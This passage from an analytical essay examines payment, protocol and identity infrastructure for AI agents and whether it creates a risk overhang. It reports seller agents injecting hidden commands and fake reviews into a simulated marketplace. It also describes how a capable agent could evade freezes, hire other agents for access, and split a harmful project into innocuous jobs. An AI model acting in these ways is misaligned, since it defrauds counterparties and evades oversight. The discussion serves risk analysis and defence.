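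The facilitator is the easiest of these companies to avoid, because an agent it refuses can use another. Circle is much harder to avoid as long as nearly every seller wants USDC. Its program for the token can block a listed address from sending or receiving USDC, whichever wallet software or facilitator the agent uses.

However, a freeze works only on money still at the address. Half of new x402 wallets make their first payment within 18 minutes of receiving funds, so a wallet would often be empty by the end of a day-long investigation. Freezing the seller's address instead could punish a business that had delivered honestly. A freeze also does not return the money to a victim, although some issuers can confiscate tokens as well.

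Agents can also create new addresses at almost no cost. If an agent divides $10,000 evenly among 1,000 addresses, freezing one address blocks access to only $10 instead of the full amount. An investigator could link the addresses through the public transfers that fund them, as Ling and colleagues did, unless the agent had sent the money through a mixer. Marino and Juels point out that stablecoins remain popular with money launderers despite issuers' powers to freeze them.

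Circle could also weaken this power by using it heavily. If it often froze agents' wallets, agents and the businesses that sell to them would have a reason to adopt a token that nobody can freeze. Denton's reply therefore holds for x402 as it is now, but x402's concentration on one token isn't a permanent feature of cryptocurrency.

### Buying without ordinary money

Denton's other reply depends on how much an agent can buy with cryptocurrency alone. FintecDaily reports that the largest category of x402 spending is the use of AI models, followed by data and search services. Agents also pay for automated security checks of computer code. A successor could find all of these useful, and could buy them without first using an exchange.

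Computing power would be an agent's most important purchase, because the agent could use it to run more copies of itself. Marino and Juels note that tests of whether a model can replicate itself already include setting up a Bitcoin wallet.

The market is still very small. Coinbase's catalogue advertised about 25,000 x402 services on Base in June 2026, but Ling and colleagues found that the listings used only 811 different payment addresses. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment, and 249 had earned $10 or more. When the researchers contacted the 910 websites that hosted the services, 474 replied with a request for payment. Advertised services received $188,000 over 280 days, or about $670 a day, which is far too little to pay for a large computing cluster.

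TFTC reports a Chainalysis finding that payments above $1 made up 95% of the value on Base, up from 49% in early 2025. FintecDaily takes this as evidence that agents have started to buy more expensive things, such as computer chips rented by the hour and data in bulk. But larger payments don't necessarily mean larger purchases, because more than half of the value in the data that Ling and colleagues examined was fictitious.

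If the market grows, Denton's chokepoint moves from the agent to the seller. A company that rents out computers for USDC still has to pay for electricity and staff, mostly in ordinary money, so it needs a bank or an exchange. Regulators could reach the seller there even if the agent makes all its payments on the blockchain. But the seller's bank would see only a legitimate business with many small customers. To find the agent, regulators would have to require the seller to identify large buyers of computing power.

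### Rules for wallets that agents hold

Existing rules apply mainly to the companies whose services or tokens a wallet uses. Exchanges and providers that hold customers' keys often have to verify their customers' identities. In the United States, the GENIUS Act of 2025 requires stablecoin issuers to be technically able to freeze tokens when lawfully ordered to. These duties apply whether a person or a program operates the wallet, but they include no general duty to find out which.

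Denton's controls would add that duty, but they are one employee's personal proposals on a Bank of England staff blog, not the Bank's policy. Denton leaves open who should be in charge. A central bank could hold the emergency powers where financial stability was at risk, consumer regulators could run the register of agents' wallets, and industry bodies could set the technical standards, or a new authority could do all three.

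Registration would be easiest to introduce for wallets that companies such as Coinbase and Amazon provide, since those companies already know which of their products are for agents. It would be much harder for an agent that creates its own key, which takes a fraction of a second and needs nobody's permission. A register would therefore cover most ordinary commercial agents but miss the uncontrolled ones that worry Marino and Juels most. If large sellers refused payments from unregistered wallets, the register could still help expose those agents, but sellers would then have to turn away people who use the same kind of wallet or find a way to distinguish them from agents.

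## Markets in which agents trade with agents

An agent can use its wallet only if someone will sell to it, and the seller may also be an agent. In an agent-to-agent market, agents on both sides find one another, negotiate, agree on terms and deliver without a person taking part in the individual transaction. People still set goals and budgets beforehand and may check the results afterwards. The magazine renewal would become such a transaction if the publisher's agent offered a discount and the subscriber's agent accepted it.

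A successor could gain more from such a market than from a set of tools with fixed functions. It could get other agents to do anything they are able and willing to do, including things it lacks the accounts or permissions to do itself.

### How agents find and hire one another

The main protocol for trade between agents is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025. Suppose a shop's agent needs product descriptions in Polish and wants to hire a translation agent it has never dealt with. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains how the protocol handles such a job.

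The translation agent's owner publishes an agent card, a file at a standard address on the owner's website. The card lists the agent's skills, where to reach it and how to log in. The shop's agent reads the card and sends a message with the descriptions. The translation agent can refuse the job, or open a numbered task and report its progress. It can also pause the task to ask for more information or a login. When it finishes, it returns the translation.

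A2A doesn't set prices or draw up contracts, so agents have to agree on both in their messages and pay through another system, such as AP2 or x402.

A2A's designers assume that agents are opaque to each other. The shop's agent sees the card and the status of the task, but not the translation agent's model, tools, memory or plans. If the translation agent hires a third agent to do the work, the shop may never find out. The translation agent doesn't learn what the text is for unless the shop's agent explains. This lets companies cooperate without revealing how their agents work, but makes it hard for anyone to see the whole of a job that several agents share.

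*A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back the protocol and companies use it in supply chains and financial services. Lists of supporters are weak evidence of actual trade. *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack* (Edwards, 2026) compared public data on downloads and programming activity and found that the most heavily announced protocols were often not the most widely used.

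AI companies have cooperated on some of these standards. Holmes, in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Agree to Develop Agent Standards Together*, reported that the three companies were about to form a group with Microsoft, Amazon and others. The group became the Agentic AI Foundation, which now oversees both MCP and A2A. In October 2026 it took on four more projects, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face and Alibaba, according to *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). The following month, *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that rival AI companies were working together on protocols because they considered communication between agents essential.

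Companies still compete to control the entry points. In June, Google, Microsoft and several business software companies backed a standard called Agentic Resource Discovery, which helps an AI application find services that can do a task. The Chinese business article *谷歌微软联手推新协议，传统科技巨头借标准战围堵Anthropic和OpenAI* (李) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the first backers, and suggests that each wants its own chatbot to be the place where office workers start their work. Shopping has rival standards too. *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) reports that Meta, Walmart, Shopify, Stripe and the software company Sierra launched the protocol in October, although Shopify and Stripe already supported a competing one run by Visa.

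These efforts have made more progress on helping agents find one another than on establishing whom each agent acts for. Microsoft said that its discovery standard doesn't replace authentication or a company's own decisions about whom to trust. Edwards considers identity and delegation the least settled parts of the field, with many competing approaches and no clear winner. Edwards runs two companies in the identity business and so has an interest in this conclusion, but Microsoft's caveat is consistent with it.

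### Magentic Marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers tested how well language models trade when both sides are agents. In the main simulation, customers' agents ordered from Mexican restaurants' agents. Each customer wanted one to three dishes and one or two amenities, such as outdoor seating or live music. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 restaurants, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 restaurants. The customers, restaurants and money were all invented.

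A customer's agent could search for restaurants, exchange messages with them, receive an offer and pay. At first, it did not know which restaurants had the amenities the customer required, and the restaurants did not know the customer's budget. Bansal and colleagues scored each purchase as U = V × F − P. V is the value of a suitable meal to the customer, P is the price, and F is 1 if the order met every requirement and 0 otherwise. They set V at twice the average price of the dishes. If the dishes cost $20 on average, a customer who paid $18 for a suitable meal gained $22, while one who paid $18 at a restaurant without the required outdoor seating lost $18.

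When the software gave each agent the three best-matching restaurants, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents did worse when they had to write their own searches, but the leading commercial models still did better than a simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes and ignoring amenities. Some small open models struggled. Qwen3-14b, for example, sometimes stopped before paying and sometimes bought far too much.

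When the researchers showed agents 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning, so it could probably do better. Most models contacted only a few of the restaurants they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more restaurants didn't generally lead to better choices.

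All the models also tended to accept the first offer they received. Replying quickly gave a restaurant an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. In a real market, this would give businesses a strong reason to make their agents faster rather than better. A simple remedy may be for the marketplace to collect offers for, say, a minute and show them to the buyer's agent all at once.

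Some of the restaurants' agents cheated by claiming fake awards, inventing reviews, or warning that rivals had caused food poisoning. Others hid commands in their descriptions, such as an "emergency" instruction not to contact any other restaurant. Bansal and colleagues report biases and weaknesses across the models they tested. Developers have since replaced those models several times, so today's agents may be harder to fool, but dishonest sellers can also use stronger models.

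### Better deals or safer markets

A stronger model can help its user by negotiating a lower price or by finding a more suitable meal, and the scoring formula helps to separate the two. Adding the restaurant's revenue P to the customer's gain U gives U + P = V × F, so the price cancels out. If we ignore the restaurant's costs, an agent that bargains $4 off a suitable meal moves $4 from the restaurant to the customer and leaves the total unchanged. An agent that finds a suitable meal instead of an unsuitable $20 one raises the total by $40.

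Unlike better matching, which benefits both sides, better bargaining benefits only the user whose agent does it. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. They worry that people with access to the best agents and the most computing power would pull further ahead, because agents could negotiate far more often than people do, which they call high-frequency negotiation.

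The Microsoft results don't show that newer models make a market safer. GPT-5 handled a long list worse than the older GPT-4o, though the low reasoning setting may explain that. The main score also measures only the gains to customers, so it would not count harm to a restaurant that lost business to false rumours, or to anyone outside the market.

Live trade so far provides little evidence about whether better models cause fewer problems. Hodge could attribute only a small share of the value of x402 payments to agents, and payment records don't identify which model made a purchase, so they can't be used to compare models.

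### The flash crash of 2010

Agents can trade faster than people can supervise them. If two agents finish a negotiation in two seconds and a person needs a minute to review it, one reviewer can check only one deal in 30. Trading in financial markets has long been too fast for people to review each trade, and the best-known failure in these markets was the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Regulators at the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reconstructed it in a joint report that September.

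Share prices had already been falling that day because of worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The company had set the program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price. An earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours, but this one took about 20 minutes.

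High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts at first, then began selling them, largely to one another. This raised trading volume, so the fund's program sold even faster. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price fell more than 5% in under five minutes.

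At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise, even though the fund's program was still selling.

Trading in individual shares was disrupted for longer. Many firms' systems had stopped trading because prices were moving so unusually, which left few serious buyers or sellers. Some orders were matched with placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use, so shares changed hands for as little as one cent or as much as $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m. That evening, the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices more than 60% away from their earlier level, which meant that an investor who had sold at half price could not have the sale cancelled.

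Tomašev and colleagues treat the crash as a warning about markets of AI agents. The regulators' account supports this, because no program had to malfunction for the crash to happen. The fund's program followed its instructions, and the other firms' programs responded in ways that made sense for each firm.

### Cascades among language-model agents

Language-model agents could produce the same kind of feedback. An agent whose jobs are running late might buy more computing power, which would slow down other agents and lead them to buy more too. Agents might also stop trading at the same time, as the firms' systems did in 2010, particularly if many run on the same model and respond to a strange message in the same way.

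Other features of the crash would carry over less well. E-mini contracts are identical and have one public price, so a sale immediately affected everyone, whereas a badly translated product description has no effect on the price of a hotel room. Language models also take seconds or minutes to do what a trading program does in a fraction of a second, and an A2A task can easily last 20 minutes. A collapse would therefore probably unfold more slowly and stay within one kind of service for longer.

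Unlike the trading programs, which exchanged prices and quantities, agents exchange text that can contain false claims or hidden commands. If each agent that receives a malicious message passes it on to two others within five seconds, the tenth round reaches 1,024 agents within 50 seconds. If a person took ten minutes to approve each round, ten rounds would take 100 minutes, which would give somebody a chance to notice.

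Like slowing agents down, even an imperfect filter can stop such a cascade, as long as attackers can't reword the message to get past it. If every agent had a filter that caught 60% of the malicious messages, each infected agent would pass the message to 0.8 others on average instead of two, and the number of newly infected agents would shrink each round.

The two measures that limited the damage in 2010 would be harder to copy. The exchange could pause the E-mini because all trading in it passed through one company's computers, whereas two A2A agents can deal with each other directly. Exchanges could cancel share trades because buyers and sellers did not exchange the money and shares until three days later, but a stablecoin payment is final within seconds, and a buyer can't return data it has already read.

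### Accident or design, open or sealed

Whether a failure would spread further depends partly on how the market came about and what it connects to. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade, and classify these economies along two dimensions. One is whether the economy arose by accident, as agents spread, or by design. The other is permeability, meaning how easily events inside it affect the human economy and the reverse. The paper describes the dimensions in general terms, but it is easy to think of examples:

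| | Sealed off from the human economy | Open to the human economy |
|---|---|---|
| **By design** | Magentic Marketplace, with its invented customers and money | A platform on which approved agents trade real goods |
| **By accident** | Agents swapping credits that nobody will exchange for money | Agents with wallets and mailboxes dealing with each other and with ordinary businesses |

Tomašev and colleagues expect an agent economy to form without deliberate design, and to be open to the existing economy, unless people intervene. They acknowledge that a fully open one would just be AI agents taking part in the existing economy. The word "sandbox" is misleading in that case, because nothing contains the agents. A completely sealed economy would be useless, since agents must deliver something to people. The practical choice is how much to let pass between the two economies, and under what checks.

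One proposal is a special currency for agents, with some human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money. If agents could convert at most $1 million a day in total, for example, a crash inside the market could drain at most $1 million a day from the outside economy. But agents can also affect the world outside the market without moving money out of it. An agent paid entirely in the special currency could still send a fraudulent email from its user's account.

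No single company or regulator controls how open the agent economy is. Tomašev and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, in which each participant has reasons to connect its agents even if everyone would be safer with more separation. This bears on the last premise of the overhang argument, that people could not tighten the infrastructure in time. A marketplace can quickly add a delay or a limit, but agents may then move to one without it. Rules are easier to agree on before many businesses depend on the market.

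### Hiring an agent for its access

A market built for weak agents becomes an overhang when it lets a successor obtain something that was hard to get before. A very capable model is more likely to hire weaker agents for their access than for their skill, which it will seldom need. Another agent might have a phone number, a company login, a good record with a bank, or control of a robot in the right building. In one example in *Virtual Agent Economies*, an agent pays a robot to do a physical task nearby, and the robot buys information from a third agent to judge whether the price is fair.

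Letting agents hire other agents weakens a safeguard that works well for a single agent, which is to give it only the tools its job requires. An agent with a small budget can get around this limit by hiring another agent that has different tools. Auditors would then need to consider what an agent can buy as well as what its owner has connected.

Agents could hire people before these markets existed, so the markets' effects should be measured against that baseline. GPT-4 hired a person through Taskrabbit in 2023, and freelance websites offer almost any kind of office work. Markets of agents make hiring faster and cheaper, and they may also remove people who would have become suspicious.

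Suppose a successor divides a harmful project into 20 jobs that look harmless separately. If each human freelancer has a 5% chance of noticing something wrong and reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If each hired agent has a 1% chance, the chance of at least one report is 18%. These percentages are invented, and a well-trained agent might be more alert than a busy freelancer. The formula also assumes that the 20 judgements are independent, but if all the hired agents run on the same model, wording that gets past one will probably get past the rest. However, a developer who learned of the scheme could train that model to recognise it, which would protect every agent that uses it.

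If all jobs pass through one marketplace, its operator is more likely to recognise the project, because the operator can see that one customer ordered all 20 parts. When agents deal directly over A2A, nobody has that view. The design of the market may therefore affect the size of the overhang more than the number of agents for hire does.

### Competition, reputation and contracts

A successor might gain less than this suggests, mainly because markets also restrain their participants. It would meet many other agents, some nearly as capable, since several companies release strong models within months of one another. These agents could outbid it, refuse its offers or report it. If it cheated, others could stop dealing with it, and its owner could be sued for breach of contract.

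Reputation can strongly restrain an agent that wants to stay in business. Suppose an honest agent earns $1 per job and has a 99% chance of getting another job after each one. It can expect to earn $99 more in future. If cheating would end its career, the agent would lose money by committing a $50 fraud but gain by committing a $500 one. Reputation therefore prevents small frauds better than large ones, and has little effect on an agent whose plan needs only one successful deal.

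Reputation also depends on the agent being unable to start again under a new name. If new identities are easy to get and customers treat newcomers like everyone else, an agent that cheats loses almost nothing. Customers can protect themselves by giving newcomers only small jobs, but honest newcomers then miss out on larger ones. Contracts have a similar weakness because a victim needs a person or company to sue. Reputation and contracts will both remain weak restraints where identity and delegation are as unsettled as Edwards describes.

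Even with reliable identities, these restraints mainly protect the parties to a deal. A contractor that does what its customer asked keeps its contract and earns a good review, even if the work harms someone else. Competition can make this worse if customers prefer agents that ask fewer questions. In 2010, the firms trading E-mini futures competed fiercely, were known to their exchange and had enforceable contracts, but they still traded the same futures back and forth as the price collapsed.

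## Whether agents that can use ordinary websites need special infrastructure

Tool protocols, payment mandates and markets for agents add to the overhang only if a successor could not easily manage without them (premise 4). The main reason to doubt this premise is that computer-use agents can work through ordinary screens by reading, clicking and typing. According to the substitution argument, if such an agent can do whatever a person can do on a publisher's website, a special tool for renewing subscriptions adds little.

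### From screenshot to click

A computer-use agent repeats a short cycle. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it to the model along with the user's request. The model replies with an action, such as a click at a particular point or some text to type. The harness carries out the action, waits for the page to respond and takes another screenshot.

Some agents read the page's underlying list of buttons, links and text boxes, either alongside the picture of the page or instead of it. Browsers also pass this list to screen-reading software for blind people. It gives the exact name of each button but can leave out things the page only draws, such as a chart.

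Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, divides this work between the user's computer and Perplexity's servers. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), Comet runs on the user's computer and requests web pages like any other browser. When the user asks its built-in agent to find a product on Amazon, the agent takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. This division later became important in court.

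An agent can make a mistake with every action it takes. If renewing a magazine subscription on the publisher's website takes 30 actions and an agent gets each one right 99% of the time, it completes 74% of renewals. With the publisher's tool it needs only one call, so it completes 99%. An agent that gets each action right 99.9% of the time completes 97% on the website and 99.9% with the tool. The tool's advantage shrinks from 25 percentage points to three, and it would shrink further if the agent noticed and corrected its mistakes.

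### How well agents use screens

The best-known test of this skill is OSWorld, which Tianbao Xie and colleagues released in 2024. Its 369 tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet, use real software, and a program checks whether each task leaves the computer in the right state. Computer science students who had not seen the tasks completed about 72% of them, while the best model at the time completed about 12%.

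In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 completed 75% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the test. AI companies have since released several stronger models, so the leading agents can probably do better now.

An agent that matches the students may still be unable to use some websites that people can. The students were not experts in the software, and the test doesn't include sites that try to keep agents out. GPT-6 Astra still did worse than people on the hardest new CAPTCHAs, for example. But on ordinary pages, the main obstacle is increasingly site owners refusing agents rather than agents lacking skill.

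Most direct comparisons of screens and APIs date from when agents were much worse at using screens. *Beyond Browsing*, a paper by Yueqi Song and co-authors first released in 2024, tested agents on imitation websites, including a shop and a forum. Agents that could use both the pages and the sites' APIs completed 38.9% of the tasks, about 24 percentage points more than agents that could only browse. Because the browsing-only agents failed most tasks, the result doesn't show how much APIs would help today's agents, which fail far less often on screen.

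### How long the cost gap will matter

Screens also cost more to use, because the model has to examine a new picture before nearly every action. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If a renewal now costs 30 cents through the website and one cent through the publisher's tool, and both prices fall at that rate, the gap soon becomes small:

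| | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost through the website | 30 cents | 2.3 cents | 0.18 cents |
| Cost through the tool | 1 cent | 0.08 cents | 0.006 cents |
| Extra cost of a million renewals through the website | $290,000 | $22,000 | $1,700 |

The website remains 30 times as expensive, but after a year a subscriber would hardly notice the difference. The fall in price might matter much more to a scammer. The scam in the section on accidental safeguards was worth five cents per attempt, so it would be unprofitable now, when browsing costs 30 cents, but not if browsing cost 2.3 cents. The price of using screens is therefore another incidental friction, and probably a temporary one.

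These starting prices are invented, and Epoch AI's estimate may not hold for computer use. Speed may also improve more slowly than price, because an agent still has to wait for each page to load. The cost gap will therefore probably matter longest for businesses that need very large numbers of quick transactions.

### The fraud example with a better baseline

In the earlier fraud example, a strong agent passed the skill step 60% of the time and each of the three access steps 50% of the time. Infrastructure for agents raised its success rate from 7.5% to 58%.

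Now suppose the agent uses ordinary websites well enough to pass each access step 95% of the time. It succeeds in 0.6 × 0.95³, or 51%, of its attempts without the infrastructure and still 58% with it. The overhang shrinks from 51 percentage points to about seven.

When the infrastructure is available, the agent still commits about 580 frauds in a thousand attempts, but the infrastructure now accounts for only about 70 of them instead of about 500. Delaying the infrastructure would therefore prevent far less harm than it seemed to in the earlier example.

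This result assumes that skill with websites helps equally with opening an account, logging in and moving the money. Suppose instead that opening the account requires something the agent can't get by clicking, so its chance of passing that step stays at 50%. The agent then succeeds 27% of the time without the infrastructure, and the overhang is 31 percentage points. How well premise 4 holds depends on how many obstacles are like this.

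### What screens cannot replace

One obstacle for agents that can use ordinary websites is that, as Chan and colleagues point out, they are not legal entities. An agent can fill in every box on a bank's application form, but it has no passport to show when the bank checks the customer's identity. Even a Gmail account requires access to a phone number.

Most computer-use agents avoid this problem by working in the user's logged-in browser, so websites treat their actions as the user's own. This access is enough for ordinary errands, and also for serious misuse of the user's accounts. An agent acting without anyone's permission would need to steal or rent an identity, which is easy where a site checks only a phone number but harder where it checks documents in person.

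Agents have a similar problem with money. At an ordinary checkout, an agent can spend only from a card or account that someone has let it use, whereas x402 lets it pay from its own wallet.

Working through a screen is also a poor way to do things in bulk. If each of the 30 actions in a renewal takes five seconds, one agent can complete 576 renewals a day. A tool that takes one second per renewal can complete 86,400. The operator could match this by running 150 agents at once, but a website would probably notice one customer with 150 simultaneous sessions, so the operator might need many accounts as well. These limits protect against schemes that depend on huge numbers of small transactions, but not against a single large theft.

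A website also limits an agent to the choices on its pages. If the publisher's account page has no option to pause a subscription, an agent can't pause it there, no matter how well it uses the site. But an agent working for the publisher might be able to agree to a pause.

Premise 4 is therefore weak for tools that only save an agent some clicking. It is stronger for credentials and payment permissions, which companies would also have been least likely to build without weak agents. The case for an overhang rests mainly on this infrastructure for delegating authority to agents.

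### A separate entrance for agents

Substitution also weakens infrastructure meant to control agents. One example is the agent channel, an agents-only route into a service. Chan and colleagues compare it to the guest network on a Wi-Fi router, which restricts what unfamiliar devices can do. The channel could be a separate software interface, such as a browser or protocol designed for agents. It could also be built into the internet's infrastructure, for example by giving agents a dedicated block of IP addresses, the numbers that identify where traffic comes from.

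A service that gives agents a separate channel could shut it if a worm made of malicious text began to spread from agent to agent, while people continued to use the website. The service could also apply special rules to agents, such as rules for undoing mistaken orders or handling sensitive data. Records from the channel would show how much business agents were doing, which could help economists study their effects.

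A channel with an interface designed for agents can also protect them. Chan and colleagues note that attackers could hide malicious instructions in a web page through changes people can't see. Such an interface leaves fewer places to hide these instructions, although any text the agent reads could still contain them.

These controls work only on agents that use the channel. Suppose a safeguard on the channel stops 80% of the strong agent's otherwise successful frauds, reducing its success rate there from 58% to about 12%. If the agent succeeds only 7.5% of the time on the ordinary website, the channel is still its best option, and the safeguard prevents most of the harm. But if the agent succeeds 51% of the time on the website, whoever runs it can use the website instead.

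Chan and colleagues therefore warned in January 2025 that encouraging agents to use these channels could be time-sensitive. Agents then struggled with interfaces made for people, so an easier route would have been attractive, but they thought this difficulty might soon disappear. The OSWorld results suggest that much of it did in just over a year, at least for tasks on cooperative systems.

A service could still offer agents a channel with faster responses and higher request limits than its ordinary website. It could also detect visitors who move faster than people usually do, then monitor them more closely or give them access to fewer functions. Chan and colleagues point out that this would in effect create an agent channel without a new interface. An agent could avoid detection by slowing down, but it would then lose much of its advantage over people in the volume of work it can do.

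No channel would perfectly separate agent traffic from other traffic. An agent can write an ordinary program that contacts the service on its behalf, and programs unrelated to AI might use the agent channel. Chan and colleagues consider the second problem minor, because those programs would follow the same rules as agents. A channel used only by honest agents would still help people contain accidents, but it would be much less useful against an operator who intended harm.

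### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Site owners often have commercial reasons to keep agents out. An agent that poses as a person can visit a page funded by advertising without anyone seeing the adverts. It can also take a shopper straight to a product, bypassing the shop's recommendations. Imitating people gives agents access to sites, but it can turn the owners against them.

The most important legal dispute so far is between Amazon and Perplexity. Amazon's complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier to Perplexity's Comet in August 2025, and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around it (PPC Land, *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*). In October, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently and told it to stop deploying its agents in Amazon's store (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and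 Desist*).

Amazon sued Perplexity over its shopping agent in November 2025. Perplexity replied that easier shopping would bring more transactions and happier customers, and that users' login details stayed on their own computers (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool*, 2025). Amazon had a competing interest because it was developing its own shopping agents.

In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept Comet's agent out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. Harvard JOLT Digest explains that the court distinguished a customer's consent from Amazon's. On this view, a customer can't authorise an agent to enter the store after Amazon has withdrawn permission. The Ninth Circuit appeals court put the order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon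 for Now* (2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, which applies to anyone who intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. Rijo explains that the judges treated Comet's agent as a tool and the user as the person accessing Amazon's computers. Perplexity did not access those computers merely by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason.

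The judges also said a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

Amazon asked the court to reconsider. According to MLex (2026), Amazon argued that website owners are best placed to protect themselves and the public from agents' unintended actions, and should therefore set the terms on which agents enter. The court left its decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

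The case then returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court.

### What site owners can still refuse

The August decision does not give agents a general right to use websites. The judges limited it to the facts before them, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*. They decided that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers, so they did not need to settle whether a customer's permission would have been enough to authorize access.

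Where the browser runs may therefore matter in later cases. Comet runs on the shopper's own machine, and the judges accepted that Perplexity's servers did not contact Amazon's directly. ChatGPT's cloud browser and Dots use remote computers, so a site owner could argue that the AI company, not the user, is accessing the site. A court might still treat the user as responsible, but the reasoning in Comet's case would not automatically apply.

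Site owners can also keep blocking agents themselves. Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, on 20 September, after Meta declined Amazon's request to be removed from the product. Constantin reports that shoppers saw a message about an unauthorised agent violating the store's conditions of use, which customers must accept. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI too.

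Amazon objects to Muse on both safety and commercial grounds. It complains that the agent doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that a secure store lets the agent use passwords and payment methods without seeing them. Amazon also objects that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, which is mainly a commercial complaint.

Amazon wants agents to operate openly and to respect a site's decision to exclude them, but excluding them can discourage openness. If a site blocks every agent that identifies itself, agents that hide their identity get in more often, so developers have a reason to hide it. Admitting identified agents under reasonable limits would give developers a reason to be honest, and cryptographic signatures on agents' requests could let the site check who they are.

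A power to refuse agents could support agent channels if site owners used it to direct agents to a supervised entrance. Owners might instead use it to protect their own shopping assistants, leaving other agents with no legitimate way in. Contract law would restrain Meta and Perplexity better than it would restrain a criminal, because Amazon can identify and sue them. If a later agent's operator were unknown, a site would still have to rely on detecting the agent and on checks that require more than skill to pass.

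## Tracing an action to an agent and a responsible person

Victims of an agent's mistake or fraud often won't know whom to sue, as they would if Amazon had wronged them. If an agent accidentally orders 400 magazine subscriptions, the publisher will want to know which agent placed the orders, who answers for it, and whether anyone had checked that it was fit to spend money. Chan and colleagues propose separate infrastructure for answering each question.

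| Question | Infrastructure | What it needs from others | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Agent ID | Sites that ask for the ID and record it | Someone steals the ID, or the agent gets a new one |
| Who answers for it? | Identity binding | Someone to check and hold a person's or company's identity | The name is false or borrowed |
| What has anyone verified about it? | Certification | Competent and independent assessors | The assessor doesn't check, or the agent changes afterwards |

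An agent ID is at minimum a unique identifier for one agent instance, meaning a running copy with its own user, tools and history. A product's name isn't enough, because two people may use the same product while only one of their agents misbehaves. Nor is an IP address, which can change or be shared by several people. The access token an agent uses to log in to a service works better, but only at that service. An ID used across all services could show that the same agent had caused trouble on several sites. It could also link sub-agents to the agent that created them, which would help expose a harmful project split into harmless-looking tasks.

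An ID is useful only if other parties ask for it. Asking is difficult for a service that also deals with ordinary programs, which have no IDs.

Identity binding means checking the identity of a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. Chan and colleagues compare it to the number plates and registries that connect cars to drivers. The identity need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it only under set conditions, much as internet providers give customers' details to criminal investigators. Many online accounts, by contrast, are linked only to a pseudonym. One person defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts.

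A certificate makes a claim about an agent, such as which tools it can use, how much it may do without approval, or whether it deletes sensitive data after a task. If customers prefer certified agents, developers have a reason to meet the standard. But a certificate is only as reliable as its assessor. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study by Edelman found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. A certificate that is easy to get attracts dishonest sites because they have the most to gain from looking honest. Chan and colleagues suggest overseeing the certifiers and requiring them to disclose their methods. Even a good assessor can't yet guarantee some properties, such as that an agent will never break a safety rule.

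### From a person's permission to a site's check

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, describe how a person could give an agent authority that a website can verify. For an agent that may spend $500 a month on books, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. The user logs in to an identity provider, such as the company behind a "sign in with" button. The provider issues an ID token, a signed record of who the user is.
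2. The user registers the agent with the provider, or the agent's developer does this automatically. The agent gets its own token, which contains an identifier and can also describe its abilities and limits.
3. The user signs a delegation token. This refers to the other two tokens and states what the agent may do, here spending up to $500 a month at bookshops, and when the permission ends.
4. The agent presents the tokens to a bookshop.
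5. The shop checks the signatures, confirms that the three tokens belong together, and checks that the permission covers the purchase.

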